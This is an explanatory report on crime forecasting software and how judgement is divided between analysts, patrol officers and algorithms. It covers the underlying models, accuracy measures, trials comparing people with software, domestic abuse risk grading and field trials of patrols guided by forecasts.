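# How judgement is divided between analysts, patrol officers and software in crime forecasting

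## How a crime forecast is made and who decides at each step

Crime forecasting uses statistical software to estimate where and when crimes are likely to happen, or who is likely to commit or suffer them. Police forces and vendors usually call it predictive policing. In *Stuck in a Pattern*, a survey of the largest American police forces, Robinson and Koepke (2016) called that a marketing term and preferred "forecasting", because the systems give general likelihoods and do not foresee particular crimes.

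The software produces a map or a list, and people carry out the other steps. A crime analyst is a police employee, often a civilian, who studies crime data and advises commanders. Commanders set priorities and allocate officers. Patrol officers watch places and stop people. Developers, who may work for a company, a university or the force itself, make many decisions in advance that later look like the software's output.

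### Crime analysis before forecasting software

The earliest crime forecasts were pin maps. Police marked the previous week's crimes on a map and judged by eye how dense and stable the clusters were. *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* (Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1922 description of this practice. Later, the maps were drawn by computer. When *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime* (Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig, 2008) compared the common techniques, analysts were already making hot spot maps, which show where past crimes concentrate, for patrol briefings, intelligence bulletins, local crime audits and CompStat meetings. At CompStat meetings, officers review recent crime figures and discuss how to improve them.

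These maps depended on the analyst's choices. The same crimes can be shown as points, as ellipses around dense clusters, as shaded districts or grid squares, or as a smooth surface, and the choice of technique changes the location, size and shape of the hot spots.

In *Predictive Policing* (2013), a guide for American police, Perry and colleagues at the research institute RAND found that nearly every newer method has a manual forerunner. For example, analysts drew bar graphs to find the hours when crimes cluster, before software could model place and time together. They also compared burglaries in a table to see which ones the same person had probably committed, which software now does statistically. The manual methods rarely need more than a spreadsheet or a basic mapping program. Perry and colleagues thought they could work quite well with low to moderate amounts of data, meaning a data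 set small enough for an analyst to recall its key facts. Software is therefore most useful to large forces with more incidents than anyone can remember.

Some older forecasting involved no analyst. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, said that sergeants used to send extra officers to areas they thought prone to crime. He considered the practice biased and opaque, and argued that people should compare forecasting software with what police actually do rather than with an ideal.

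### Forecasts about places and forecasts about people

A place-based forecast covers small areas over short periods. The software divides the city into a grid and scores each square cell for a given type of crime. PredPol, for years the most widely used American product, marked cells 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side for each shift and crime type. A competitor, HunchLab, could also rank the crimes to expect in a cell, for example with robbery at 60% and theft from a vehicle at 7%.

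A person-based forecast attaches a score or risk level to a named person. Older instruments, such as those for people on probation, add up known risk factors; newer ones use regression to turn the same factors into a percentage. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city ran from 2012 to 2019, scored people by how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. Robinson and Koepke explained that a person's score depended partly on the records of people whom police had arrested with that person.

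Police usually send a patrol car to a flagged map cell, while a flagged person may get a visit at home, a warning or an offer of help. The person's score applies wherever they go in the city.

### Recording crimes and choosing data

Perry and colleagues describe forecast-led policing as a loop. Police collect data, analyse them and act on the result. Offenders then change their behaviour, so the data go out of date and the loop starts again. Each stage involves several decisions.

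The process starts when somebody reports a crime or an officer comes across one. Victims decide whether to call. The patrol officer who takes the report decides whether the event is an offence, which offence it is, and what time and address to enter. Some of this is guesswork, because a family returning from a two-week holiday, for example, cannot tell which night they were burgled. Analysts can correct entries afterwards, and commanders can tighten the recording rules. The software has no part in this step and uses whatever record it is given.

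Developers usually choose the data next, though they can leave part of the choice to the user. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, explained at the National Academies workshop that a system can use calls for service, arrests or all reported crimes. He said the choice affects the output because some groups report crime more readily than others and arrests reflect the biases of the police who make them. One early product used calls and the type, time and place of crimes, but no arrests. Ratcliffe worked with an algorithm that forecast victimisation more accurately when it included race. Its designers left race out by default but let users switch it on, and Ratcliffe knew of nobody who had.

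The French gendarmerie's systems used far more data about the population. PredVol, which forecast car thefts, used 600 social and demographic variables, according to *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025), a study for the civil liberties organisation Statewatch. PAVED, which forecast car thefts and burglaries, used 15, including nationality, immigration and household income.

Commanders have the most influence over which crimes to forecast. Early systems concentrated on burglary and theft, and later ones added robbery, assault and gun crime. Ferguson knew of none that forecast fraud or other white-collar crime. A force that forecasts only burglary has decided, before any model runs, whom the extra patrols are meant to protect.

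### Fitting the model

Three methods recur in place-based systems. Kernel density estimation, the most common, spreads each past crime over its surroundings and adds up the results. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the ranking, the score of a place s is

density(s) = Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / 2h²)

where dᵢ is the distance from s to past crime i, and h, the bandwidth, sets how far the influence of a crime reaches. With a bandwidth of 200 metres, a burglary on the spot adds 1 to the score, a burglary 200 metres away adds 0.61 and one 400 metres away adds 0.14. If the analyst halves the bandwidth, the burglary at 200 metres adds only 0.14, and the map breaks up into smaller, sharper spots.

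Chainey and colleagues found no agreed rule for setting the bandwidth or the cell size. Flaxman and colleagues observed that practitioners adjust such settings ad hoc and assume the result is reasonable. The basic method also gives a burglary from three months ago the same weight as one from last night if both fall within the chosen period. In *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) added time to the calculation, used a statistical test on the data to select the bandwidths, and filtered out clusters that could have arisen by chance.

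Self-exciting models come from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. They split the expected rate of crime at place s and time t into two parts:

rate(s, t) = μ(s) + Σᵢ g(dᵢ, t − tᵢ)

The first part, μ(s), is the lasting background rate of crime at the place. The second adds up the extra risk g from each earlier crime i, which happened at time tᵢ. This risk fades with distance and time. If it halves every week, a burglary adds about 6% of its original effect after four weeks. PredPol used a model of this type.

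Research on repeat crime supports the method. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and a colleague found that for two weeks after a shooting, another shooting within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected. Ferguson suggested that such contagion occurs either because the same group offends again or because the place has a weakness that encourages further crime. An arrest would help in the first case and a better lock in the second, but the formula cannot distinguish between them.

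Logistic regression starts from the characteristics of the cell and estimates the probability p that at least one crime will happen there in the period:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ)))

The x's might be the number of burglaries in the cell last month, the distance to a station or the number of bars. Fitting the model means finding the weights β that best match past outcomes. If a typical cell has a 0.2% chance of a burglary in a week, and a burglary there in the previous month has a weight of 0.7, that earlier burglary doubles the odds and raises the chance to 0.4%. The probability stays small even with a strong predictor because burglary is so rare in any one cell. Because the x's can describe streets and buildings as well as past crimes, the model can flag a cell with no recorded crimes.

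In this step, the software only calculates scores from the data and the formula. Developers choose the formula, the size of the cells and how far back the data goes. Flaxman and colleagues tested a very large number of combinations, including different grid shapes and rotations, and kept those that had forecast past years best. An analyst can do the same if the force builds its own model, but may not be able to see how a purchased model works. Robinson and Koepke found that vendors routinely treat their methods as trade secrets, even towards the police departments that use them.

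### Setting the threshold and measuring accuracy

Each method scores every cell, but none determines how many cells to flag. The sensible number depends on how many officers are free to visit them, so a commander chooses it unless the vendor has already set it.

Researchers judge the flagged cells by two measures:

hit rate = crimes in flagged cells / all crimes

prediction accuracy index = hit rate / share of the area flagged

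The index, which Chainey and colleagues introduced, divides the hit rate by the share of the city flagged, because a map that flagged the whole city would have a hit rate of 100%. In a city with 10,000 cells and 20 burglaries a week, for example, the software might flag 100 cells that turn out to contain 4 of the burglaries. The hit rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The flagged cells make up 1% of the city, so the index is 20. They contain twenty times as many burglaries as 100 cells picked at random would on average.

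But at least 96 of the 100 flagged cells had no burglary. Some critics use "hit rate" to mean the share of flagged cells where a crime occurs, which here is at most 4%. Patrol officers can therefore be right to complain that they keep driving to places where nothing happens, even when a vendor accurately advertises a twentyfold gain over chance.

Moving the threshold changes both measures. If the commander asks for 500 cells and these catch 10 burglaries, the hit rate rises to 50% and the index falls to 10. Scores from studies that flagged different shares of a city are therefore hard to compare. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018) reports that a self-exciting model caught more crimes in Bogotá than a plain kernel density map. Its results are for 10% of the area flagged, where the index cannot exceed 10 however good the model is. Because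 the index depends on the size of the flagged area, Hu and colleagues plot it as a curve over many sizes.

Lists of people have thresholds too. Robinson and Koepke described Chicago's list as a ranking of 400 to 1,400 people. By 2016, more than 280,000 residents had a score high enough to draw the police department's attention, according to a July 2026 review of predictive policing by the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

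### From the list to the street

Where the force permits it, an analyst can edit the forecast before it reaches a patrol by deleting a cell, adding another or writing a note on what to look for. The analyst may know that police have already caught the burglar, or that a cluster of thefts at one address reflects how a shopping centre files its reports. Dutch analysts came to replace the forecasts of the national Crime Anticipation System with their own recommendations.

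Explaining why a place is on the map takes local knowledge. The UK government's April 2026 plan to halve knife crime gives an example from Lambeth, in south London, where a national map of knife crime highlighted two small areas. Police and local authorities then had to work out the main cause, which was mobile phone robbery, as well as which streets and junctions the robberies happened on and where people were hiding the knives.

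The commander decides who sees the forecast and what they should do about it. The French gendarmerie showed PAVED's maps only to commanders, while officers in the field could open PredVol's maps on tablets. Perry and colleagues rank the possible responses from simple to complex: sending more officers to the flagged area, choosing tactics that suit the type of crime, and trying to remove whatever makes the place risky. They hypothesised that the more complex responses would work better.

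The patrol officer decides whether to go to a flagged area between emergency calls, how long to stay and whom to stop. Software can put some pressure on these decisions. One early system, for example, recorded how long officers spent in each target area. A flag can also give officers more powers. In areas that Berlin's police have classed as affected by crime, partly on statistical grounds, officers may check identities and search people without concrete suspicion. In France, a source told researchers cited by Ferris and Lyall that police used PAVED's hot spots to persuade prosecutors to authorise identity and vehicle checks.

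Afterwards the officers record some or all of what happened. Arrests and new crime reports enter the database, so patrols can influence later forecasts. An uneventful half hour in a parked car may go unrecorded. Robinson and Koepke found that the systems they surveyed appeared not to track the details of enforcement, which makes it hard for a force to work out later how its patrols used a forecast.

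### Use in 2026

American police took up forecasting software after 2009, when the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded seven police agencies to develop models. Robinson and Koepke found that by 2016 at least 20 of the 50 largest forces had used such a system and another 11 were exploring one. Many of the best-known programmes have since closed. Los Angeles ended LASER, its person-based programme, in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020. Chicago retired its Strategic Subject List in 2019. The sheriff's office of Pasco County, Florida, had sent deputies on repeated visits to people whom an algorithm had flagged. It agreed in a 2024 settlement never to run such a programme again.

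Crime forecasting has outlasted products such as PredPol. The R Street Institute reports that PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and that SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over its clients and now sells forecasting as part of a wider suite. Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that forecasting is now commonly embedded in everyday police systems. Federal agencies have also built their own systems. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page (2026) summarises a 404 Media investigation reporting that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers who are not suspected of a specific crime.

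The use of crime forecasting varies across continental Europe. Ferris and Lyall counted three German states with hot spot forecasting systems, down from six in 2018. France has discontinued PredVol and PAVED, while Spanish police use place-based systems widely, including one nationally. The European Union's AI Act prohibits forecasting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits, but the European Commission's guidelines exclude place-based forecasts from the ban.

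The UK government's knife crime map divides England and Wales into nearly 1.5 million hexagons of about 0.1 square kilometres each. The April 2026 plan provisionally allots £15 million over three years to improve the map, partly with AI. All the knife crime that police recorded in the year to March 2025 fell within less than 2.5% of the hexagons. Nobody had flagged those hexagons beforehand, so this figure describes past crime and is not a hit rate. Forecasts are due by 2030. The government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* (2025) lists criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders among the possible inputs, which would add information about people to a forecast about places.

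Police there also use person-based scores. West Yorkshire Police, for example, have a tool that scores how likely an individual is to reoffend. Statewatch's *England and Wales* (2026) reports that the tool is among the systems mapped by Probable Futures, an academic project that found at least 27 AI tools of all kinds in active use in policing, prosecution, prisons and probation. In June 2026 the Home Office's new national centre, PoliceAI, opened with £75 million over three years to test AI tools and roll them out to all forces, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026).

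### What each kind of study can observe

Most research tests the forecast rather than what police do with it. Youngsub Lee of University College London and colleagues found 161 studies of place-based forecasting, of which 155 tested algorithms on past data and six tested police action in the field. Tests on past data, like accuracy contests between people and software, can measure how well flagged cells match the crimes that police later recorded, but not whether a patrol would have gone to those cells or what difference it would have made.

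Field trials compare areas where police act on forecasts with areas where they work as usual, so they test the whole process from briefing to patrol at once. If crime does not fall, the forecast may have been poor, or officers may never have visited the forecast cells. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if someone measured where the patrols went.

A researcher has to be present to see an analyst delete a cell or a sergeant skip the map at a briefing. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021) draws on three years of field research in Germany and Switzerland. Such research can uncover practices that no database contains, but it covers only a few forces that agreed to let researchers in.

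To isolate a single decision, researchers run experiments in which they give people the same case with and without the software's advice and measure how much their answers change. However, participants risk less than officers on duty. Override records capture many real decisions, but only where the system requires people to log their disagreement. They also miss people who formally accept the software's output but ignore it in practice.

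Lawsuits and official audits can reveal documents that police and vendors would otherwise keep private. In Los Angeles, basic facts about the forecasting programmes came out only after years of litigation over public records. Chicago's inspector general had internal access to the Strategic Subject List and found unreliable scores, poorly trained staff and weak access controls. Lawsuits and audits tend to follow trouble, so they overrepresent programmes that went wrong. An auditor who wants to know why an officer stopped someone in a flagged cell also still depends on what the officer wrote down.

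## Accuracy contests between people and software

Psychologists compared expert judgement with statistical rules long before police bought forecasting software. In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians and simple formulas had forecast the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would offend again. The formulas usually did as well as the clinicians or better, and later reviews in many fields found the same. A formula gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas an expert may weigh them differently from one case to the next. Some researchers think people can get this benefit without software. Geographic profiling, for example, estimates where a serial offender lives from the locations of the crimes. In *Clinical versus actuarial geographic profiling strategies*, Bennell, Taylor and Snook accepted that calculation has advantages but made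 a case for people who follow simple rules of thumb.

### Analysts and an aftershock model in Los Angeles and Kent

The most detailed contest between crime analysts and forecasting software took place in Los Angeles and in Kent, in south-east England, between 2011 and 2013. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) compared analysts with a self-exciting, or aftershock, model. For each 12-hour shift in each police division, the analyst and the model each marked twenty 150-metre-square cells to capture as many of the coming crimes as possible.

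A patrol may prevent a burglary that a map forecast, which makes a good forecast look wrong. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on maps that officers never saw. In Kent, officers saw neither the analyst's map nor the model's, so the researchers could compare the two on the same 58 days. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, officers received one of the two maps each day, chosen at random. The researchers scored the other map, so they tested the model on 117 days and the analyst on a different 117 days.

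The table gives the hit rates as shares of all crimes. The researchers calculated the last column afterwards as a simple benchmark that ranks cells by the number of crimes in the previous week.

| Police division | Model | Analyst | Count of the past seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

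The model captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. Both missed more than 90% of crimes but did far better than cells picked at random, which would have captured 0.1% of crimes in Kent and 1% in Southwest. In Maidstone, the model captured 60 crimes over the 58 days and the analysts captured 42. The researchers used one-sided tests, meaning they tested only whether the model was better. A two-sided test would double the Maidstone p-value to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold. But the model also led in all three Los Angeles divisions where patrols used the maps, capturing 4.2% of crimes to the analysts' 2.2%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

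The analysts could use any information they liked. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on 80 cells, or about three minutes a cell at most, and relied mainly on where prolific offenders and their associates lived, worked and spent time. In Los Angeles, three analysts each spent one and a half to two hours a day on recent crime reports and seven-day crime maps. The model used only the type, time and place of crimes, but it went back 365 days and ran again early each morning with the latest reports.

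None of this research gave the analysts a measurable advantage over the seven-day count. The analyst did slightly better than the count in Kent and slightly worse in Southwest, but all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The model therefore beat analysts who forecast about as well as a simple count. A count of the whole past year would have been harder to beat, and Mohler and colleagues report no accuracy score for one.

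The longer record probably explains much of the model's lead. In Southwest, 97% of the cells the model flagged on one day appeared again the next day, and 62% were still there after thirty days. For the analyst, the figures were 27% and 3%. The model mostly flagged places with lasting crime problems, while the analyst moved the cells to follow the previous night's crimes. Depending on the division, 8% to 19% of the analysts' cells had no crime during the trial. The researchers suggest that choosing twenty places for every shift strained the analysts' memory. Telling the analysts to start from a year of data might have narrowed the gap.

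The format also suited the model. Analysts do not normally present their knowledge as twenty small squares per shift, and a crime just across the street from a flagged cell counted as a miss. Kent's analysts worked within a system that directs police towards known offenders and discourages them from reacting to random events. They earned no credit for knowing who had probably committed a burglary, only for marking the cell where the next one happened.

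### Patrols guided by the two sets of maps

Patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, used the maps on 510 days. Each day, once both maps were ready, a random draw decided which one officers got for the next 24 hours. The maps looked identical apart from the position of the cells, and neither officers nor commanders knew which kind they had. Commanders told officers to spend their free time in the flagged cells but let them choose their tactics. Officers logged each arrival and departure on the computer in their car. Visits averaged about 20 minutes, and officers spent similar amounts of time in both kinds of cell.

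The researchers then estimated how crime in the whole division changed with patrol time, separately for model days and analyst days:

crimes per day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in flagged cells

Here μ is the number of crimes expected in the division without patrols in the flagged cells, and β is the change for each extra minute of patrol there. On model days β was −0.00098, or about one crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes. At average patrol levels, this is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a fall of 7.4% from the 58 expected without those patrols. On analyst days β was −0.00047, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

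Mohler and colleagues did not test whether the model's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' maps. The two values of β differ by 0.00051, with a standard error of roughly 0.00067, so chance could easily have produced the difference. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, nevertheless describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant reduction compared with patrols based on analysts' forecasts.

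The random draw decided which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the cells. Officers had more time to patrol the cells when fewer calls came in, and days with few calls may also have little crime. Quiet days could therefore account for part of the apparent effect of patrols, on both model days and analyst days.

In the published totals, Foothill had 346 crimes on 62 model days and 347 on 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 and 986, on 117 days of each kind, and North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes on model days and 8.9 on analyst days. All three differences favour the model, but they are tiny. The researchers' estimates imply a gap of only about a third of a crime per division per day, which could easily go undetected in a trial of this length. The trial is good evidence that the model forecast crime better than the analysts did, but weak evidence that the better forecasts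 prevented more crime.

Two of the seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, which sold such forecasts. Three others sat on its advisory board, and the remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses the ties to PredPol, which matter most for choices the researchers made themselves, such as the cell size and the strength of the simple benchmarks.

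### What patrol officers know about hot spots

Patrol officers know their area more from what they see and hear than from crime records. Ratcliffe and McCullagh, in *Chasing Ghosts?* (2001), tested the old police saying that a good officer knows where the crime is. They asked 65 officers in three parts of Nottinghamshire, England, to mark the hot spots for three types of crime on street maps of their own area. The researchers then compared the marks with hot spots that software had found in police records.

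For home burglary, between 62% and 91% of the officers' marks in each area fell inside a computed hot spot. For vehicle crime and burglary of non-residential buildings, the share was between 37% and 60%. The hot spots covered 7% to 25% of the ground, so the officers' marks fell inside them two to seven times as often as random marks would have. Some apparent mistakes may have been correct, because the survey asked about the six months to February 1998, while the latest complete records covered the year to April 1997, though officers in discussion groups said that crime patterns had not changed in between.

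The discussion groups also helped explain why officers knew more about home burglary than vehicle crime. Officers attended burglaries, met upset victims and talked about the cases with colleagues. They seldom went to vehicle crimes, because victims usually reported them by telephone to a central desk. Officers regarded vehicle crime as inevitable and spread all over the area, but the computed maps showed that it was concentrated. Briefings did little to correct this belief, since sergeants read out lists of addresses and no station could display crimes on a map. One officer said that a few locations were easy to remember but that vehicle crime brought "information overload".

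What officers know about crime depends partly on how a force divides up the work. Nottinghamshire had recently begun sending specialists to record burglaries. Victims got a better service, but one inspector said the change, which had nothing to do with forecasting software, took away ordinary officers' knowledge of where burglaries were happening. At least one of the three areas later introduced a local crime mapping system in response to the study.

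Officers' judgement did much worse in a study in Northern Ireland. Macbeth (2015), in *Evidence-based vs. experience-based targeting of crime and harm hotspots in Northern Ireland*, examined areas that officers had drawn on a digital map to request extra patrols, usually for about four weeks. Officers in the north-west of the region drew 79 of these areas, called Waymarkers, in 2014. Macbeth, who worked for the police there, compared them with that year's hot streets, where the number of recorded crimes and antisocial behaviour incidents was more than one standard deviation above the average for streets with any crime. Of 19,217 streets, 263 were hot, and they accounted for 39% of the incidents.

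The Waymarkers covered 4,070 streets but included only 99 of the 263 hot ones. Macbeth concluded that more than 97% of the streets inside them were false positives. This overstates how badly the officers did, because 93.5% would have been false positives even if the same number of streets had included every hot one. The officers' main failure was missing 62% of the hot streets, although the areas they drew covered a fifth of all streets.

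The thesis also reports an odds ratio of 2.3, which means that the odds of being inside a Waymarker were 2.3 times as high for a hot street as for any other. It wrongly presents this as evidence that officers chose the wrong streets more than twice as often as the right ones. Officers did better than chance overall, though not in Londonderry, the city where more than half of the incidents happened.

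In this comparison, the statistical map used the same year's crimes to define the hot streets, so it could not miss any. Macbeth acknowledged that the thesis had not tested which method better forecasts future crime. The officers also had aims that the count of hot streets did not measure. Of the 79 Waymarkers, 35 concerned matters such as rural crime, drugs, road accidents or the security situation.

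In a 2019 article based on this work, Macbeth and Ariel drew a stronger conclusion. They wrote that statistical hot spots accurately forecast future incidents while Waymarkers were nearly always misplaced, and that preventive policing should rely on statistics. The best support for this is the stability of the hot streets. In the thesis, the correlation between a street's total incidents in one year and in another was between 0.75 and 0.84. For home burglary, the subject of 12 of the Waymarkers, it ranged from −0.19 to zero, so knowing which streets had the most burglaries one year was little help in finding those with the most the next.

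### Officers' risk grades in domestic abuse cases

Police in the United Kingdom also make forecasts about people when they attend domestic abuse incidents. Most forces use the domestic abuse, stalking and honour-based violence (DASH) form. The officer asks the victim 27 questions and then grades the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. No binding formula sets the grade, and the officer is supposed to combine the answers with professional judgement. Victims in high-risk cases get the most help, including a plan agreed between several agencies.

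Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, checked the risk grades officers gave to 41,570 cases of abuse by partners or former partners in one large police force. Within a year, police had recorded another attack on the same victim in 5.6% of the cases, counting only attacks that caused injury or were at least as serious. Officers had graded only 5.7% of those repeat cases as high risk.

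The researchers also measured how well the grades ranked cases, using the probability that a randomly chosen case with later serious harm ranks above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The officers' grades scored 0.544, while a logistic regression using the answers to the same 27 questions scored 0.596. None of the seven other statistical methods did meaningfully better than the regression. Turner and colleagues estimated that a force using the model would correctly identify about 40 more of some 1,800 serious repeat cases a year while flagging the same number of cases.

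This is close to the kind of comparison Meehl had in mind, because the officers and the formula worked from the same answers. The formula was slightly more accurate, but both did badly. Officers gave most weight to the victim's fear and to whether the abuse was getting worse. The abuser's criminal record and problems with drugs, alcohol or mental health predicted later harm better, though still weakly.

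Inaccurate answers on the form were part of the problem. Police records contradicted 52% of the forms that recorded the abuser as having no history with the police. Preliminary analysis also suggested that some officers made better forecasts than others and collected more informative answers, perhaps because they were better at talking to victims. A model that uses the form also depends on how well officers collect those answers.

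The comparison puts the officers at a disadvantage in two ways. First, when a high grade leads to help that prevents an attack, the grade looks like a false alarm. Turner and colleagues thought this had little effect on their results, because officers had graded so few of the later victims as high risk. Second, the officers may not have been trying to forecast an attack within a year. Richards (2009), who wrote the form, states in *Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour Based Violence* that risk assessment "is not a predictive process". A high grade means that serious harm could happen at any time, so the grade can be correct even if no harm follows.

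Forces also differ widely in how they use the grades. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites a police inspectorate report on 28 forces. Ten of them graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80% that way. This variation is unlikely to reflect real differences in danger, so an officer's grade partly depends on the force's policy.

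Grogger and colleagues studied calls to Greater Manchester Police between couples or former couples. Violence with injury or a sexual offence followed within a year in 11.8% of cases, and in 88.8% of these, officers had not graded the case as high risk. Of the cases they did grade as high risk, 84.4% were not followed by such an offence. If a high-risk grade counts as a forecast of such an offence and any other grade as a forecast of none, officers were right about 82% of the time. Forecasting no violence in every case would have been right 88% of the time but would have protected nobody, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness.

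The models did better when the researchers assumed that missing a dangerous case is worse than raising a false alarm. They did better still when they used two years of criminal records for the victim and the abuser instead of the DASH answers. Adding the answers to those records improved the forecasts only slightly. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, likewise found that the form contributed almost nothing to their new model. The model's accuracy differed between ethnic and socioeconomic groups, but it was more accurate than the police grades for every group.

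The Centre for Economic Performance, a research centre at the London School of Economics, summarised the Manchester result in absolute numbers. Among 16,203 cases there were 1,917 repeat attacks, and officers had not graded 1,702 of these as high risk. Models based on criminal records could identify up to 1,234 of the 1,702. This figure is not directly comparable with the 40 extra cases in the earlier study, which held the number of flagged cases constant and used the same answers. The Manchester models had better data, and a model that penalises missed cases heavily will also flag more people. A force with limited places in its support services would need to know how many of the 1,234 the model finds when it flags no more cases than officers do.

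### Combining forecasts and choosing a response

No analyst or officer in these contests received the model's forecast to correct. In Kent the analyst and the model agreed on only about 14% of cells, so a combined map might have captured crimes that either one alone missed. The published results do not show how large this gain could have been, because they omit the number of crimes that both captured. These studies used data from 1996 to 2019, and none included a language model or an analyst who used one.

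Some evidence supports combining statistics with rules devised by people. Wilpen Gorr and YongJei Lee found in 2015 that kernel density maps worked better together with non-statistical rules than alone, according to Macbeth and Ariel. Macbeth and Ariel thought this might reveal a weakness of kernel density maps rather than a strength of human judgement, or might apply only to temporary hot spots. Grogger and colleagues proposed a different combination for domestic abuse. Software would use criminal records to identify the most urgent calls, and police would then use a better questionnaire to separate the real dangers from the false alarms.

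A forecast of where crime will occur does not explain why it occurs there or what police should do. Macbeth and Ariel concluded that officers' judgement is better suited to choosing a response than to choosing a place. They may be right, but they tested only the choice of places. Each Waymarker came with a reason and instructions for patrols, and nobody tested whether these were sensible. Crime records also lack some of the knowledge that officers need. In parts of Northern Ireland, for example, the threat of terrorist attack can make a high-crime street too dangerous for an ordinary patrol.

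The Los Angeles trial could not test analysts' advice on tactics either, because patrols received only a map and chose what to do in each cell. The Kent analyst's knowledge of prolific offenders might have been more useful to detectives planning an arrest than to patrol officers, but the trial measured only crimes inside the cells.

Researchers studying domestic abuse have begun to examine responses separately from forecasts. In a presentation, Grogger (2024) asked both whether police risk assessment predicts further violence and whether it protects victims. Black, Grogger and colleagues (2023), in *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, examined two responses, charging the abuser and offering the victim protective services based on the police risk grade. Police need to know what each response achieves as well as who is at risk, because the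 victims in most danger are not necessarily those a particular service would help most.

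## Field trials of patrols guided by forecasts

The Los Angeles trial did not establish whether a better forecast prevents more crime. Researchers in several other American cities have tested whether acting on a forecast prevents crime at all. In each city, commanders and patrol officers decided how to use the forecasts, and their decisions could affect the result as much as the software did.

### How incomplete delivery hides an effect

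Suppose a commander wants officers to spend 30 minutes per shift in each of 20 flagged cells, or 600 minutes in all. If the officers reach ten of the cells and stay 15 minutes in each, they patrol flagged cells for 150 minutes, a quarter of the intended time.

The effect on crime in the whole district depends on three quantities:

fall in district crime = h × d × e

The proportional fall in district crime is h × d × e, where h is the hit rate (the share of the district's crimes that occur in the flagged cells), d is the share of the planned patrol that officers deliver, and e is the share of crime in the flagged cells that the full plan would prevent. The formula assumes that the effect is proportional to patrol time and that offenders do not move elsewhere. If the forecast captures 10% of crimes, officers deliver a quarter of the plan, and the full plan would prevent 20% of crime in the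 cells, district crime falls by 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.5%. In a district that would otherwise have 400 crimes during the trial, that is two fewer crimes.

District crime also falls by 0.5% if officers carry out the whole plan but the forecast captures only 2.5% of crimes, or if the forecast is good and officers carry out the plan well but the patrols prevent only 5% of crime in the cells. A force therefore cannot tell from crime totals alone whether it needs closer supervision of officers, a better forecast or different tactics.

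### Rare crimes in small cells

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, compared ways for police to use forecasts from a single program, HunchLab. They randomly divided 20 of the city's 22 police districts into four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard at roll-call, the briefing before a shift, which cells HunchLab had flagged, and could give those cells extra attention between other duties. Districts in the second group also assigned a marked car, usually with two officers, mainly to patrol those cells. The third group used an unmarked car instead, often with officers in plain clothes. The fourth group had no access to the software and worked as usual.

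The trial covered daytime property crime for 90 days in the summer of 2015. After a new random draw, it covered violent crime in the evening and at night for 92 days the following winter. HunchLab flagged three cells in each district for each eight-hour shift. Officers in the dedicated cars decided how often to visit each cell and how long to stay. Because a cell was little bigger than a city block and many streets were one-way, the cars kept passing through neighbouring streets. The researchers therefore counted crimes in the flagged cells and in every cell touching them.

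The table shows how crime in these areas differed from crime in the control districts, with 95% intervals for property crime.

| What the district did | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Told officers at roll-call | +11% (−57% to +175%) | +56% |
| Added a marked car | −31% (−73% to +78%) | +24% |
| Added an unmarked car | +13% (−57% to +184%) | +4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The marked cars did best against property crime, which fell by 31%, but the results are compatible with a large fall or a large rise. The article gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.208 for this fall, but the estimate and its standard deviation imply that the value is one-tailed, which would make the two-tailed value about 0.4. Property crime also appeared about 40% lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left, though chance could explain this too. The abstract calls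 the benefits "substantial", but the discussion section more accurately calls the evidence modest.

The main difficulty was the small number of crimes. Police recorded 68 property crimes in the counted areas of the five control districts over the 90 days, or about one per district every six or seven shifts. A 31% cut would remove 21 of them, about one per district every three weeks. Totals for individual control districts ranged from 8 to 22, so ordinary differences between districts could easily create or hide a gap of that size. Violent crimes were rarer, at about one per district every 19 shifts.

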